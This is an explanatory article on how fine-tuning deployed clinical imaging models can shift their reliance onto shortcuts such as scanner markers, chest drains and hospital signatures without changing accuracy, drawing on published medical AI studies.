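# Detecting changes in what clinical AI models rely on when they are fine-tuned after deployment

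## What fine-tuning can change in a clinical model

A clinical AI model is a program that takes medical data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, and returns something a clinician can use, such as the probability of pneumonia. Developers train it on past cases with known diagnoses. After the model reaches hospitals, the manufacturer, or sometimes the hospital, may train it further on newer or more local data. This further training is called fine-tuning. It changes some or all of the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine how an input becomes an output. Each set of parameter values is a version of the model.

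Checking that a new version is at least as accurate as the old one can miss a change in what the model relies on. Two versions can be equally accurate on the same test images, though one responds to the appearance of the lungs and the other responds partly to a label that the scanner prints in the corner. The second version may do this because the label and the disease tend to occur together in that hospital's images. The difference would not show in the accuracy figures until the hospital changed its labels or another hospital with different labels installed the model.

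### From a scan to a score

An image classifier is usually a deep neural network, a long sequence of layers that each transform the numbers coming from the layer before. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide such a network into two parts. The backbone turns the pixels of the scan into a list of numbers, the representation. The prediction layer, which comes last, multiplies each number in the list (a feature) by a weight and adds up the results. For a single disease this last step fits on one line:

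score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

The h's are the features, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The features have no labels such as "fluid in the lung" or "female", so nobody can tell from the list which information is being weighted.

To turn a score into a decision, the user sets a threshold and counts patients who score above it as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who score below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random diseased patient scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

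AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update added 0.1 to every score, the AUC would stay the same, but false positives at the old threshold would increase. AUC can also fail to show differences between patient groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 299 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None had a significant race difference in AUC at either hospital, but at a shared threshold the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other.

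### Which parts an update alters

The smallest kind of update trains a new prediction layer and leaves the backbone unchanged, so every image keeps the same representation and only the weights on the features change. Partial fine-tuning also retrains some of the backbone, often its last few layers, and full fine-tuning retrains all or nearly all of it.

A fourth option is to keep the original parameters fixed and train small additions to them. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a rank of 4, B and A together hold 8,000 numbers, while W holds a million. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison on CT scans in which LoRA trained 68,100 parameters and full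 fine-tuning trained 62.1 million.

Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models, large models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks, to medical images. Of these studies, 31.1% used small additions of this kind, 16.7% used full fine-tuning, 5.0% used partial fine-tuning, and 35.6% combined several methods or applied them in sequence. A new last stage was added to a fixed model in 8.7%, but this understates how common the method is because the review excluded studies that used it alone. No method consistently performed best. Only 68 studies reported how many parameters they trained, so readers often won't be able to tell how much of a model an update changed.

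The number of parameters trained matters less than it may seem, because methods that train similar numbers can adapt different parts of a model. In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM, a foundation model that outlines structures in medical images, in six ways. Full fine-tuning trained 93.7 million parameters. The other five methods each trained between 4.1 and 4.4 million, but some adapted the part of the model that processes the image, some the part that draws the outline, and some both.

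The same options exist for language models. *Decoding large language models for radiology* points out that fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights, so rewriting the instructions in a prompt is not one of these options.

### Who updates a model, and why

Manufacturers have the most obvious reasons to fine-tune a deployed model. Healthcare Dive reports an example from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, in which the maker of an intensive-care alarm retrains it on more data to reduce false alarms. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the agency's guidance about planned updates, lists other reasons, including accepting images from a new source and serving a subgroup of patients for whom more data have become available. The manufacturer may install the same updated model everywhere or a different version at each site, and the update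 may be manual or automatic. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device, can allow the manufacturer to make such changes without a new application for each one.

Hospitals fine-tune models because their patients and equipment differ from those in the original training data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers five academic and two community hospitals, and found that fine-tuning by type of hospital improved performance at six of the seven. But models fine-tuned on more community-hospital data performed worse at the academic hospitals. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models* proposes one large shared model for cancer care with a small local addition for each hospital, and presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing across sites.

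Privacy is another motive for fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes a radiation oncology department that fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3 on 14,479 of its own physician letters inside the hospital's network. The model learned the department's style, including its salutations and the doctors' titles, and no patient data went to an outside company.

The supplier of the underlying foundation model may be neither the device maker nor the hospital. *Large language models for structured cardiovascular data extraction* fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o through a commercial interface that let users adjust only one relevant training setting and gave no access to the model's architecture. Such customers cannot inspect how the training changed the model internally. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the product built on it also changes, even if the customer has altered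 nothing.

### A marker in the corner of the image

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines, and the one in intensive care prints "ICU" on its images. Each machine produces 500 images, and 200 of the intensive-care images and 50 of the others come from patients with pneumonia. The marker is a cue, meaning any property of the input, medical or not, that a model could use. It is also a shortcut, because it predicts the label in these data without being a sign of the disease. A model that relied only on the marker would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 60% and an AUC of 0.70. If the hospital then set both machines to print "ICU", the model would give every patient the same score and its AUC would drop to 0.5.

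A real model would combine the marker with the appearance of the lungs. Encoding the marker is different from relying on it. A model encodes the marker if someone can tell from its representation whether the marker is present. It relies on the marker if removing the letters from the image, without changing the medical content, changes its prediction.

Encoding does not imply reliance, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let o stand for the cloudiness of the lung and m for the marker (1 if present, 0 if absent). Imagine a representation with two features, h₁ = o + m and h₂ = o − m. Half the difference between them is m, so the marker is perfectly encoded. A prediction layer with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 nevertheless computes

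0.5(o + m) + 0.5(o − m) = o

and the marker cancels out. Glocker and colleagues make the same point with coloured shapes: sorting by colour and sorting by shape may require the same two features with different weights, and the ability to do one then says nothing about whether a model uses the other.

Suppose an update shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The sum becomes o + 0.2m, so the model has begun to rely on the marker, although the backbone and every representation are unchanged.

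Large models can also encode a patient characteristic strongly without relying on it much. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 chest X-rays to approximate this reliance. They removed a characteristic from the representation, retrained the last layer and measured how far the AUC fell. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the representation with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing sex lowered the AUC for lung and heart findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUC more (by 0.018). Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found a similar mismatch in eye photographs. Removing age reduced accuracy on glaucoma most in the model that encoded age least strongly.

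Kim and colleagues' result is limited because their procedure removes only the linear traces of a characteristic. A small neural network could still recover sex from what remained, with an AUC of 0.97. They also kept the backbones fixed, and they leave open whether a model that encodes a characteristic without relying on it would still not rely on it after fine-tuning. Further training could draw on information that the earlier version encoded but did not use.

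Reliance is not always a fault. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A glaucoma model that responds to an old-looking disc may be using age as a shortcut or detecting changes that the disease causes. Sharma's study is an attempt to tell the two apart.

### Four changes that go by the name of drift

People who work with clinical AI use "drift" loosely. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* uses it for a decline in a model's performance, while Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, use it for a shift in the inputs. Any of four things can change without the other three.

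Data drift is a change over time in the inputs or patients while the model stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the examples of a model trained on elderly patients and then used for younger ones, and of an outbreak that makes a rare disease common. A model may well remain accurate despite drift. Kore and colleagues followed a chest X-ray model at a Canadian hospital group through the first wave of COVID-19. Its AUC hardly changed, although a statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of the new disease, with some delay.

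Performance can also fall when the images stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls this concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. If doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, some answers that used to be correct become wrong, even if neither the patients nor the model has changed.

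Representational drift is a measurable change in how a model represents the same images from one version to the next. It can be harmless. For example, if an update doubles one feature and halves the weight on it, the representation changes but the scores stay the same. In the MedSAM experiments of Haralovic and colleagues, similarity to the original model's representations was only weakly related to performance on two sets of skin images, the type used for fine-tuning (correlations between −0.35 and 0.29). On ultrasound images and mammograms, which the fine-tuning had not included, similarity in the part of the model that draws the outline correlated with better performance (0.69 to 0.79). The same amount of representational drift may therefore matter for one hospital's images but not for another's.

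In the marker example, the model's reliance changed when the weights moved from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, while the images and representations stayed the same. The AUC would hold steady or rise slightly as long as the marker kept predicting pneumonia at that hospital. Something similar has happened in practice. When Sharma partly fine-tuned a retinal model on a small set of eye photographs, its AUC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, while the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes nearly doubled.

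Each change calls for a different comparison, and for different access.

| Change | What to compare | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Inputs from two periods | The images, or records of scanner and patient |
| Falling performance | Scores and true diagnoses from two periods | Scores and confirmed diagnoses |
| Representational drift | Representations of the same images in two versions | The inside of both versions |
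| Change in reliance | Both versions' responses to a cue when the medical content is the same | The ability to run both versions on chosen images, or scores together with patient data |

A manufacturer can usually meet all of these needs before release. A hospital that bought the model may have only the model's scores and patient records, and it learns the true diagnoses late or never. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, note that nobody can determine sensitivity or specificity in real time, and suggest using the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for the true diagnosis. That comparison can reveal falling performance, but a version that has started to use the "ICU" marker may agree with the radiologist as often as the previous version did. The question is who could notice such a change in reliance, with what access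 to the two versions, and whether they could notice it before the marker stops predicting the disease.

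## Listing the cues to test for: documented shortcuts in medical AI

Testing whether an update has made a model rely on a cue requires naming the cue first, so the work starts with a written list of suspected cues for the device. Published cases are the obvious source, but they show different things. In some, researchers trained a network to recognise the cue itself, which shows only that the images contain the information. In others, they showed that a diagnostic model encodes the cue, but fewer cases show that the model relies on it.

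It helps to sort the cues by what a tester can do to them. A tester can erase a printed marker and run the model again. A scanner's texture or a tissue stain affects the whole image, so the tester has to reprocess the image or scan the same specimen twice. No simple edit removes a patient's age or sex, so the usual test compares patients who differ in that trait but are similar in other recorded ways.

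### Markers, tubes and ink

One of the first well-documented cases comes from pneumonia detection. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on new images from both and from a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Because of this difference, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's when each was tested separately, where knowing the hospital can't help.

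To check whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals' images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. The results are still strong evidence that the models relied on which hospital an image came from, but the evidence is indirect because nobody changed that cue in the images.

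A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It responded to the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but erasing the tokens would not hide the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

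The same thing happened within Mount Sinai, where the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different makers, and the archive stored one maker's images with black and white reversed. A network told the two departments apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

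DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed directly that models relied on shortcuts. They assembled their training data in a way that was common at the time, taking COVID-19 images from one collection (408 X-rays, many of them cropped from journal figures) and negative images from another (the NIH's). Any difference between the collections therefore predicted the disease. The models lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Heat maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the letters that mark left and right.

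The team then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive image. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches, at most four had as large an effect. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the models used the letters but not the letters' average effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the score. Shoulder position differed in a similar way in the Spanish data, so testing at another hospital might not have exposed that shortcut.

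A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on the NIH images and saw that many of the missed cases had no drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without, so it did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Its overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

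Those numbers don't prove reliance on drains, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found that images with drains scored higher across datasets, in both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Reliance is the most likely explanation, but a tester would still want to remove only the drain from an image.

Models that read skin images may rely on surgical ink and rulers, because doctors tend to mark and measure the moles that already worry them. The National Academies cite a 2021 paper on shortcut learning in skin cancer models among their examples of the problem. A clinic can test for ink quite easily by photographing the same mole before and after marking it.

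### Cues spread through the whole image

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUCs were 0.63 and 0.73, although a knee joint doesn't show what a person eats or drinks. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes such results to differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and reports that a network could also predict the year of the X-ray. When the researchers blocked one of these cues, the networks used others they had previously ignored. A manufacturer that trains a new version to ignore one cue should therefore retest for the other cues on the list.

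Such cues can be as simple as sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* introduces classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, and applies them to COVID-19 datasets. If a classifier that responds only to sharpness can separate patients with the disease from the others, the dataset contains a sharpness shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A manufacturer could run this check on its fine-tuning data before training. The check would show which shortcuts the data contains, but not whether the fine-tuned model relies on them.

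Pathology has the most thorough evidence on hospital signatures, because each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way. In June 2026 BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, and its partners published PathoROB, a public benchmark that measures how much these differences affect foundation models. It contains about 100,000 patches of tissue from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue or cancer. The researchers balanced the datasets across centres, ran 20 foundation models on the patches and examined the representations the models produced.

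PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, goes back to de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For every patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar representations and counted how many matched it:

R = (neighbours of the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

If an average patch had 30 neighbours with the same type of cancer and 40 from the same centre, R would be 0.75, and the centre would shape the representation more than the biology. Of the ten models de Jong and colleagues tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. The two classified cancers about equally well (83% accuracy).

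None of the 20 models in PathoROB was fully robust. Simple classifiers could identify a patch's medical centre from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. Several models grouped patches by centre first and by biology second. For patches from two Dutch hospitals, Phikon-v2's representations separated the patches by hospital, while Virchow2's separated them mainly into tumour and normal tissue, and only secondarily by hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the models scored 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index with a maximum of 1, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

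Most of this is evidence of encoding, but some of the errors suggest reliance. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by a vote among their nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had produced wrong answers. With five centres, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, the closest of them came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time.

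The PathoROB researchers could reduce but not eliminate the problem by correcting for the centre afterwards. Retraining the model may do more. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning ten models to ignore scanner and stain raised their average PathoROB score from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, but the original Phikon improved only from 0.48 to 0.63. On patches from five Dutch centres that the fine-tuning had not included, Phikon-v2's representations had clustered by centre and not at all by whether the patch contained cancer. After fine-tuning, they clustered by whether it contained cancer and not by centre. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues work for Waiv, which released two of the fine-tuned models.

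A strong signature in the representation isn't enough to predict how a finished diagnostic model will behave. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes controlled experiments that varied the stain and scanner for soft-tissue tumours. Three foundation models (UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN) were fairly robust to these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

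### The patient and the route through the hospital

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports on 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. The data also included five facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about the hospital's process, such as the scanner model, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Neural networks could predict all 19 from the image better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for scanner model and 0.79 for priority.

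The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. To find out what that performance depended on, the researchers built test sets in which the patients without fractures increasingly resembled the patients with fractures.

| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Patient facts and hospital process | 0.52 |

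With everything matched, the model did no better than chance, so its apparent skill came mainly from these variables. The study's AUC of 1.00 was for recognising the scanner, but *SHORTKIT-ML*, a recent framework for detecting shortcuts, wrongly describes scanner identity as predicting hip fracture perfectly. Badgeley and colleagues also tested another group's hip fracture model in the same way, with fewer variables to match on. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, so a cue that one model relies on heavily may have little effect on another model for the same task.

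Race is harder to locate in an image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists generally believe they can't do this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the researchers never identified the features responsible. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, and some information survived even when they shrank the image to 4 by 4 pixels. Cropping or blurring is therefore unlikely to remove race. But the researchers trained these networks to recognise race, so the results don't show that diagnostic models use it.

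Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether models that encode age, sex or race more strongly also have larger differences in error rates between groups. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, most of them variations on the same few tasks. To measure encoding, they froze each disease model's backbone and trained a new last layer to predict age, sex or race. Among models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, those that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between old and young patients (a correlation of 0.82). Among models that detect pneumothorax, the corresponding correlation for sex was 0.59.

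Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, but error rates could also differ because a disease looks different in older patients. Later work has not settled the matter. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray foundation model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists'. Yet Kim and colleagues found little sign that their models relied on sex. Age, sex and race belong on the list, but each model still has to be tested for reliance on them.

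### A sample list for a chest X-ray device

*RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on editing chest X-rays, groups the known shortcuts into markers of the hospital or ward, patient characteristics, and medical devices. The sample list adds scanner settings and workflow, which mattered in the pneumonia and hip fracture cases.

| Cue | How to test it | What the hospital must store |
|---|---|---|
| Left/right markers, "portable" or ward labels, arrows | Remove or swap them | The original image and the position of each marking |
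| Chest drains, pacemakers, other tubes and lines | Remove them | Which devices are visible, and when staff inserted them |
| Patient position and direction of the beam | Alter the whole image, or compare matched patients | The view (front-to-back or back-to-front), and whether the patient was upright |
| Scanner and image processing | Alter the whole image | Maker, model, software version, compression, and whether black and white are reversed |
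| Hospital and department | Alter the whole image, then compare matched patients | Site and department codes, and whether the scanner was portable |
| Urgency and timing | Compare matched patients | Order priority, and the date and time of the order and the scan |
| Age, sex, race and body size | Compare matched patients | Age, recorded sex, self-reported race, height and weight |

Hospital and department need two tests because erasing the visible labels doesn't remove the other traces that identify them. Every row also needs a diagnosis that doesn't come from the model.

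Image files in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, usually record the scanner, view and date, and the patient's age and sex. Order priority is usually stored in another system, and somebody has to label chest drains from the image or the radiologist's report. Hospitals often remove identifying details from files before sharing them, which can delete fields that the tests need. The hospital and the manufacturer would benefit from agreeing beforehand on which fields to keep.

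They can also use the stored fields to decide which cues to test first, by counting how often each cue occurs with and without the disease in the fine-tuning data. If 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and few others do, the drain goes to the top of the list. They need to repeat the counts for every update, since data from a new hospital or scanner can contain associations that earlier data did not.

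### Looking for cues nobody listed

A list of cues covers only what its writers thought of and what the hospital recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises this objection to the standard practice of dividing test cases by their metadata, which can't expose an image flaw that the metadata doesn't record. The simplest remedy is for a radiologist to look through the errors for common features, which is how the chest drains were found. When a model is updated, the radiologist can start with the cases on which the old and new versions disagree. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that can narrow the search by picking out images for people to check. A reviewer may still miss a rare or subtle pattern.

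Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search. They grouped all the pneumothorax cases into two to five clusters by the similarity of the model's representations, then compared the clusters with the highest and lowest error rates. Only 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error one, so a person comparing them would probably have spotted the difference. The same procedure failed on X-rays of limbs, where metal hardware was about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

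*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* gives a reason to expect such failures. Training pushes a network to discard variations that don't help with its task, so an image fault may affect performance without the affected images forming a cluster. This objection is weaker for cues such as the medical centre, which pathology models clearly encode.

DeGrave and colleagues searched the images for cues instead of starting from a list. They trained a generative network to make COVID-19-negative X-rays resemble those in the positive collection, and the reverse, then looked at what it changed. The network altered the lungs, as expected, but also the left/right markers and the edges of the images. A person still has to decide which of the changes are medical.

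Another approach is to cover the part of the image that contains the disease and see whether the model still performs well. Using this method, *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but its performance figures showed no sign of one in glaucoma detection. Masking can't separate a shortcut from the disease when both appear in the same place, as signs of age and glaucoma do in the optic disc.

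## How fine-tuning shifts reliance while accuracy stays the same

A shortcut can improve a model's fit to its fine-tuning data as much as a real sign of disease can.

### Two versions with the same accuracy

Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a model on 500 patients with a disease and 500 without it. A sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung, appears in 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones. A scanner marker happens to appear in the same proportions. The old version classifies a patient as diseased if the sign is present, and the new version does so if the marker is present. After the hospital reorganises its scanners, the marker appears in half of each group.

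| Where the marker appears | Old version (follows the sign) | New version (follows the marker) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of diseased, 20% of healthy | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% |
| 50% of each group | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% | Sensitivity 50%, specificity 50% |

Comparing the versions patient by patient might have exposed the difference earlier. If the sign and the marker occur independently within each group, the versions disagree on 320 of the original 1,000 patients. But if the sign and the marker always occur in the same patients, the versions agree on everyone, and no test on the unaltered images can distinguish the versions.

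A real update is more likely to make the model use the marker alongside the sign than instead of it, which improves performance at first. Assume again that the two cues are independent within each group. A model that weights both cues equally has an AUC of 0.90 on the original patients, compared with 0.80 for a model that uses the sign alone. After the reorganisation, its AUC falls to 0.73, while the sign alone still gives 0.80. A hospital that chose the model with the higher AUC on its own patients would therefore have picked the one that later did worse.

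### Why training picks up a shortcut

Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the training cases. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives no basis for choosing between two features that reduce the error by the same amount. The labels record who has the disease, but not which part of the image the model should use to detect it.

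Even a model that relies only on the sign will start to use the marker if developers fine-tune it on the original 1,000 patients. Say the old version gives a probability of 0.8 when the sign is present and 0.2 when it is absent, which is correct on average. Of the 500 patients with the marker, 340 have the sign, so the version predicts 340 × 0.8 + 160 × 0.2 = 304 cases of disease among them. The true number is 400. Giving the marker some weight closes part of this gap. In a last layer like the one in the first section, trained with the usual error measure, the first step changes the marker's weight by

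η × average of (label − score) × m

where η is the step size and m is the value of the marker feature, here 1 if the marker is present and 0 if it is absent. The average is (400 − 304)/1,000 = 0.096, so the weight rises.

The same formula shows why some cues are easier to learn than others. If the backbone represents the marker as 3 instead of 1, the first step changes the weight three times as much, and the weight then multiplies a value three times as large, so the step has nine times the effect on the sum used to compute the score. Crisp printed letters may well produce a larger value than a faint shadow.

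Small local datasets add chance associations. With 20 diseased and 20 healthy patients, a marker unrelated to the disease has about an 8% chance of being at least 30 percentage points more common in one group. With 500 in each group, the chance is practically zero. A backbone that encodes dozens of irrelevant cues will probably include a few that happen to separate diseased from healthy patients in a small training set.

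Fine-tuning can also damage useful features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), a general machine-learning paper, shows that training the whole network changes the features of images like those in the training data more than the features of other images. The last layer adapts to the changed features and may then misclassify images from elsewhere. When the new images differed greatly from the training data, full fine-tuning could be less accurate than training the last layer alone. Training the last layer first and then the whole network improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. An update to a deployed model often starts from a trained last layer, which should limit the distortion, but an update that adds a diagnosis may need a new last layer.

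### Adding data from a second hospital

Adding data from a second hospital may not solve the problem, because that hospital has different scanners and a different disease rate. Together, these differences led Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models to use the hospital as a shortcut.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding training data from a second hospital does harm, using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They trained one model on images from one hospital and another on images from two, then tested both models at both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups (diseased and healthy patients at each hospital) and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though that hospital was included in the test. When they held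 the number of training images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut should improve on diseased patients at hospitals where the disease is common and on healthy patients at hospitals where it is rare, and get worse on the other two groups. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. For most diseases, the result was worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate. Additional data almost always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, possibly because pneumonia is harder to see, so the hospital adds more to the prediction.

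Another approach is to remove healthy patients from one hospital's data until both hospitals have the same disease rate. This balancing was better than leaving the data unbalanced in 45 of the 47 cases, but better than using one hospital's data alone in only 33. In 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing reduced accuracy, probably because it discarded data.

The study is good evidence that combining data from several hospitals can create a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often updates create one. The researchers trained every model from a network pretrained on everyday photographs instead of updating a deployed model. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, and adding many healthy patients tends to lower a model's scores, which could account for some of the decline.

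### Labels influenced by the earlier version

Once a model is in use, its output can affect the diagnoses that later become training labels. In the hospital example, after the reorganisation, the marker appears in half of both the diseased and healthy patients, and the deployed version follows it. If doctors accept the model's answer unchecked for a random 20% of patients and diagnose the rest correctly, they miss 50 of the 250 diseased patients without the marker and wrongly diagnose 50 of the 250 healthy patients with it. The records then show the disease in 60% of patients with the marker and 40% of those without it, although the true rate is 50% for both.

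A version trained on these records would learn to use the marker. If the test labels came from the same records, some of its errors would count as correct answers. The hospital can avoid this second problem by testing on a fixed set of cases diagnosed by doctors who didn't see the model's output.

Direct evidence from deployed devices is hard to find. The closest parallel is research that uses one model's predictions as training labels for another. Phuntsho and colleagues discuss an example from endoscopy and warn that training the models to agree can entrench wrong predictions as easily as useful ones.

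### Whether lighter updates are safer

An update that changes less of the model is not necessarily safer, though many developers expect it to be. Freezing the backbone prevents distortion of its features, but a new last layer can still give weight to any cue the backbone encodes. In Compton and colleagues' study, every disease model encoded the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals missing from its training data.

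*Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues, 2026) compared a light update, which trained a simple classifier on a frozen model's representations, with a heavier one that also fine-tuned the model's last two blocks of layers. Both updates used IDRiD, 516 retinal photographs taken with one type of camera. The updated models were then tested on 1,600 photographs from another dataset, DeepDRiD. RETFound and EyeCLIP are foundation models for eye images, MedSigLIP is Google's model for medical images in general, and ViT-L/16 is a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The table gives the AUC for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

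| Model | IDRiD, frozen | IDRiD, partly fine-tuned | DeepDRiD, frozen | DeepDRiD, partly fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 0.933 | 0.869 | 0.799 | 0.595 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.912 | 0.882 |
| EyeCLIP | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.771 | 0.822 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.573 | 0.724 |

Freezing was clearly better for RETFound, and an ordinary accuracy test on IDRiD would have shown that. The same test would have revealed much less about ViT-L/16, whose two versions differed by only 0.017 on IDRiD but by 0.151 on DeepDRiD, where the more heavily updated version did better. Nouyed and colleagues didn't test for shortcuts, so the reason for these differences is unknown.

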